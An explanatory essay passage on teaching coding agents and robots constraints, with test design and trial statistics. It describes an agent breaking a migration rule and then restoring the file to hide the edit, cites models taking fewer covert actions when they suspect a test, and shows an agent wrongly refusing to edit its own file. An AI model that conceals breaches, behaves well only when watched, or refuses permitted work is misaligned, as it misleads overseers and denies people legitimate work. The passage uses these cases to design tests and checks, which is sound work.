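People can state a constraint while they demonstrate. In *Robust Robot Learning from Demonstration and Skill Repair Using Conceptual Constraints*, Mueller, Venicx and Hayes (2018) let users who were guiding a robot arm mark when a constraint applied, such as keeping a cup upright until it was over a bowl. The program lines up the demonstrations in time, divides them into stages and generates points for the arm to pass through, discarding any that break the constraint for that stage. A single annotated demonstration could be enough to repair a skill that poor demonstrations had spoiled, without anyone having to find and remove the poor ones.

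This method has two problems. Mueller (2020), in *Abstract Constraints for Safe and Robust Robot Learning from Demonstration*, notes that the program checks only the chosen points, so the arm can break the constraint between them unless they are close together. Marking constraints is also a substantial burden. Luebbers, Brooks and colleagues, in *Augmented Reality Interface for Constrained Learning from Demonstration*, explain that users have to apply constraints they can't see while moving the arm.

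*ARC-LfD* (Luebbers, Brooks and colleagues, 2021) lets the user edit constraints after the demonstration. A headset shows the robot arm's planned path in the room and draws a height limit as a flat plane, a tilt limit as a cone and a position limit as a cylinder. Points on the path that break a constraint turn red. The user can adjust a constraint, choose which part of the path it covers, and see the new path before the arm moves.

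In three trials, the arm adapted to a rotated crate, a new obstacle and a bowl in a different place. Each skill used eight earlier demonstrations and needed no new ones. Viewing the path, adding a constraint and approving the result took 120 seconds on average. The trials show that the system works, but they don't show that it saves a beginner effort, because the only user was a member of the research team. *MOMO* (2026) offers a similar preview on an ordinary screen.

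A developer can do much the same with a short note on a past fix: "The new migration file was required. Editing the tests first was just how I did it." The agent can then tell which pattern to copy and which to ignore. In robotics, *ConceptACT* (Karalus and Schwenker, 2026) uses such notes only during training, so the robot doesn't need them afterwards.

### Choosing the test cases

However the person conveys a constraint, only new tasks can show whether the agent learned it. A useful test includes ordinary cases in which the constraint binds, cases in which it looks relevant but doesn't apply, and cases in which breaking it would make the task easier. For the migration rule, these might be:

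| Kind of case | Task | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| The rule binds | Add a column for discount codes | Create a new migration file |
| The rule looks relevant but doesn't apply | Correct a migration file that the agent created on this branch | Edit the file |
| Breaking the rule would make the task easier | Fix a failing test when changing one word in an old migration file would make it pass | Create a new migration file, or stop and ask |

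The middle row provides the out-of-scope cases for measuring spillover, and the other two rows provide the in-scope cases for measuring compliance. Running the in-scope tasks without the rule shows whether the agent would have left old files alone anyway.

The tester has to inspect the log as well as the result. An agent could edit an old migration file, rebuild the test database from it, and then restore the file. The final files would look correct, and only the log would show the edit.

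Test tasks should differ from those used for teaching, because an agent may simply remember a particular answer. They should also look like ordinary work, since some models behave better when they suspect a test. Schoen and colleagues found that models took fewer covert actions in that case.

### How much a clean result proves

If an agent breaks a rule with probability p on each trial, its chance of getting through n independent trials without a breach is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with 60 clean trials, set this chance to 5%:

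(1 − p)⁶⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049

Sixty trials without a violation give 95% confidence that the true violation rate is below about 5%, but they don't show that it is zero. At a rate of 4.9%, the agent would still have an 86% chance of breaking the rule at least once in the next 40 tasks where the rule applies. Lowering the limit to 1% takes 299 trials without a violation. Dividing 3 by the number of such trials gives a quick estimate of the limit.

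Trials on similar tasks are not independent. Ten runs of the same task share the same files, wording and temptations, so an agent that handles the first run well will probably handle the other nine well too. Statisticians often adjust for this with the formula

effective trials = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

where m is the number of runs per task and ρ measures how alike the results for the same task are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. For 60 clean runs made up of six tasks with ten runs each, the approximate limits are:

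| Similarity ρ | Effective trials | Highest plausible breach rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 4.9% |
| 0.1 | 32 | 9% |
| 0.5 | 11 | 24% |
| 1 | 6 | 39% |

Sixty different tasks run once each are therefore much more informative than six tasks run ten times.

In the pouring task studied by Tabrez and colleagues, statistical significance depended on what counted as a separate result. The number of questions did not differ significantly between methods when the researchers compared results across the 18 people's sentences (p = 0.1). The difference was significant (p < 0.0001) when they reshuffled the order of equally ranked questions 100 times and treated each shuffle as a separate result. The shuffles show that the order of these questions didn't determine the outcome, but they don't add data from more people.

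### A two-hour plan for the coding agent

The developer in the discount example has two hours to teach an agent the team's constraints and test whether it follows them. The times and results below are invented, and the times include only the developer's work.

1. Interview, 25 minutes. A colleague goes through the discount fix with the developer, using some questions suggested by a language model, and they look at ten rejected patches. They find five constraints: leave old migration files alone, reproduce a bug before fixing it, add no new packages, keep patches small, and match the style of the module. The developer can explain the first four. Further questions about style produce only "I know it when I see it", so that constraint goes to demonstrations.

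2. Written rules, 20 minutes. The developer writes four rules and decides three edge cases for each. Eleven of the 12 decisions match the wording. The exception is a 90-line patch that mostly moves code without changing it, so the developer exempts moved code from the size rule. If the decisions still didn't match after one rewrite, past fixes marked "fine" or "too big" would probably work better than a third wording.

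3. Demonstrations, 15 minutes. The developer chooses four past fixes in the right style and adds a note to each about what was required and what was incidental. None of them needed a change to the database, so the migration rule has to rely on the written version.

4. Scope, 10 minutes. The agent restates each rule and asks about two doubtful cases, including the reporting database. The developer can answer both. If an answer depended on something the agent can't see, such as whether a customer's database had already run a file, the agent would have to propose the edit and wait for approval or correction.

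5. Supervised work, 20 minutes. The agent does four real tasks and shows its plan before each one. The developer objects to a plan to change a function that old migrations call, and adds this case to the written rule. A second objection concerns style, and the developer still can't put it into words, so the corrected patch becomes another example. If the agent repeated a mistake after a correction, the developer would add an automatic check where a program could detect the mistake, and more examples where it couldn't.

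6. Test, 20 minutes. There is time to test only one constraint properly, so the developer picks the migration rule, which is the most expensive to break. A language model drafts 20 new tasks and the developer checks them. In eight the rule binds, in six it only looks relevant, and in six breaking it would make the task easier. The agent does each task three times without supervision, and a program checks the files and the log.

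7. Repair and second test, 10 minutes. The developer makes any changes the first test calls for and runs the agent once on each of 20 fresh tasks of the same kinds.

In the first test, the agent obeys the rule in all 24 ordinary runs but breaks it in three of the 18 runs where a breach would help. All three breaches occur in the same task, and they show up only in the log because the agent restores the old file before finishing. The agent had restated the rule correctly, so new wording is unlikely to help. The developer instead adds a check that blocks any change to those files.

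The agent also refused to correct its own new migration file in two of the 18 runs where the rule didn't apply. It overgeneralized the written rule, which already allows such edits, so the developer adds an annotated example of one.

In the second test, the check stops one attempted edit, no breach gets through, and the agent corrects its own files without trouble. The rule applies to only 14 of the new tasks, and seeing no breaches in that many trials rules out only breach rates above about 19%. The developer therefore has to rely mainly on the check, and should read its code and try to get around it. No program can judge a patch's style, so the developer keeps reading patches for style and goes back to corrections when one looks wrong.
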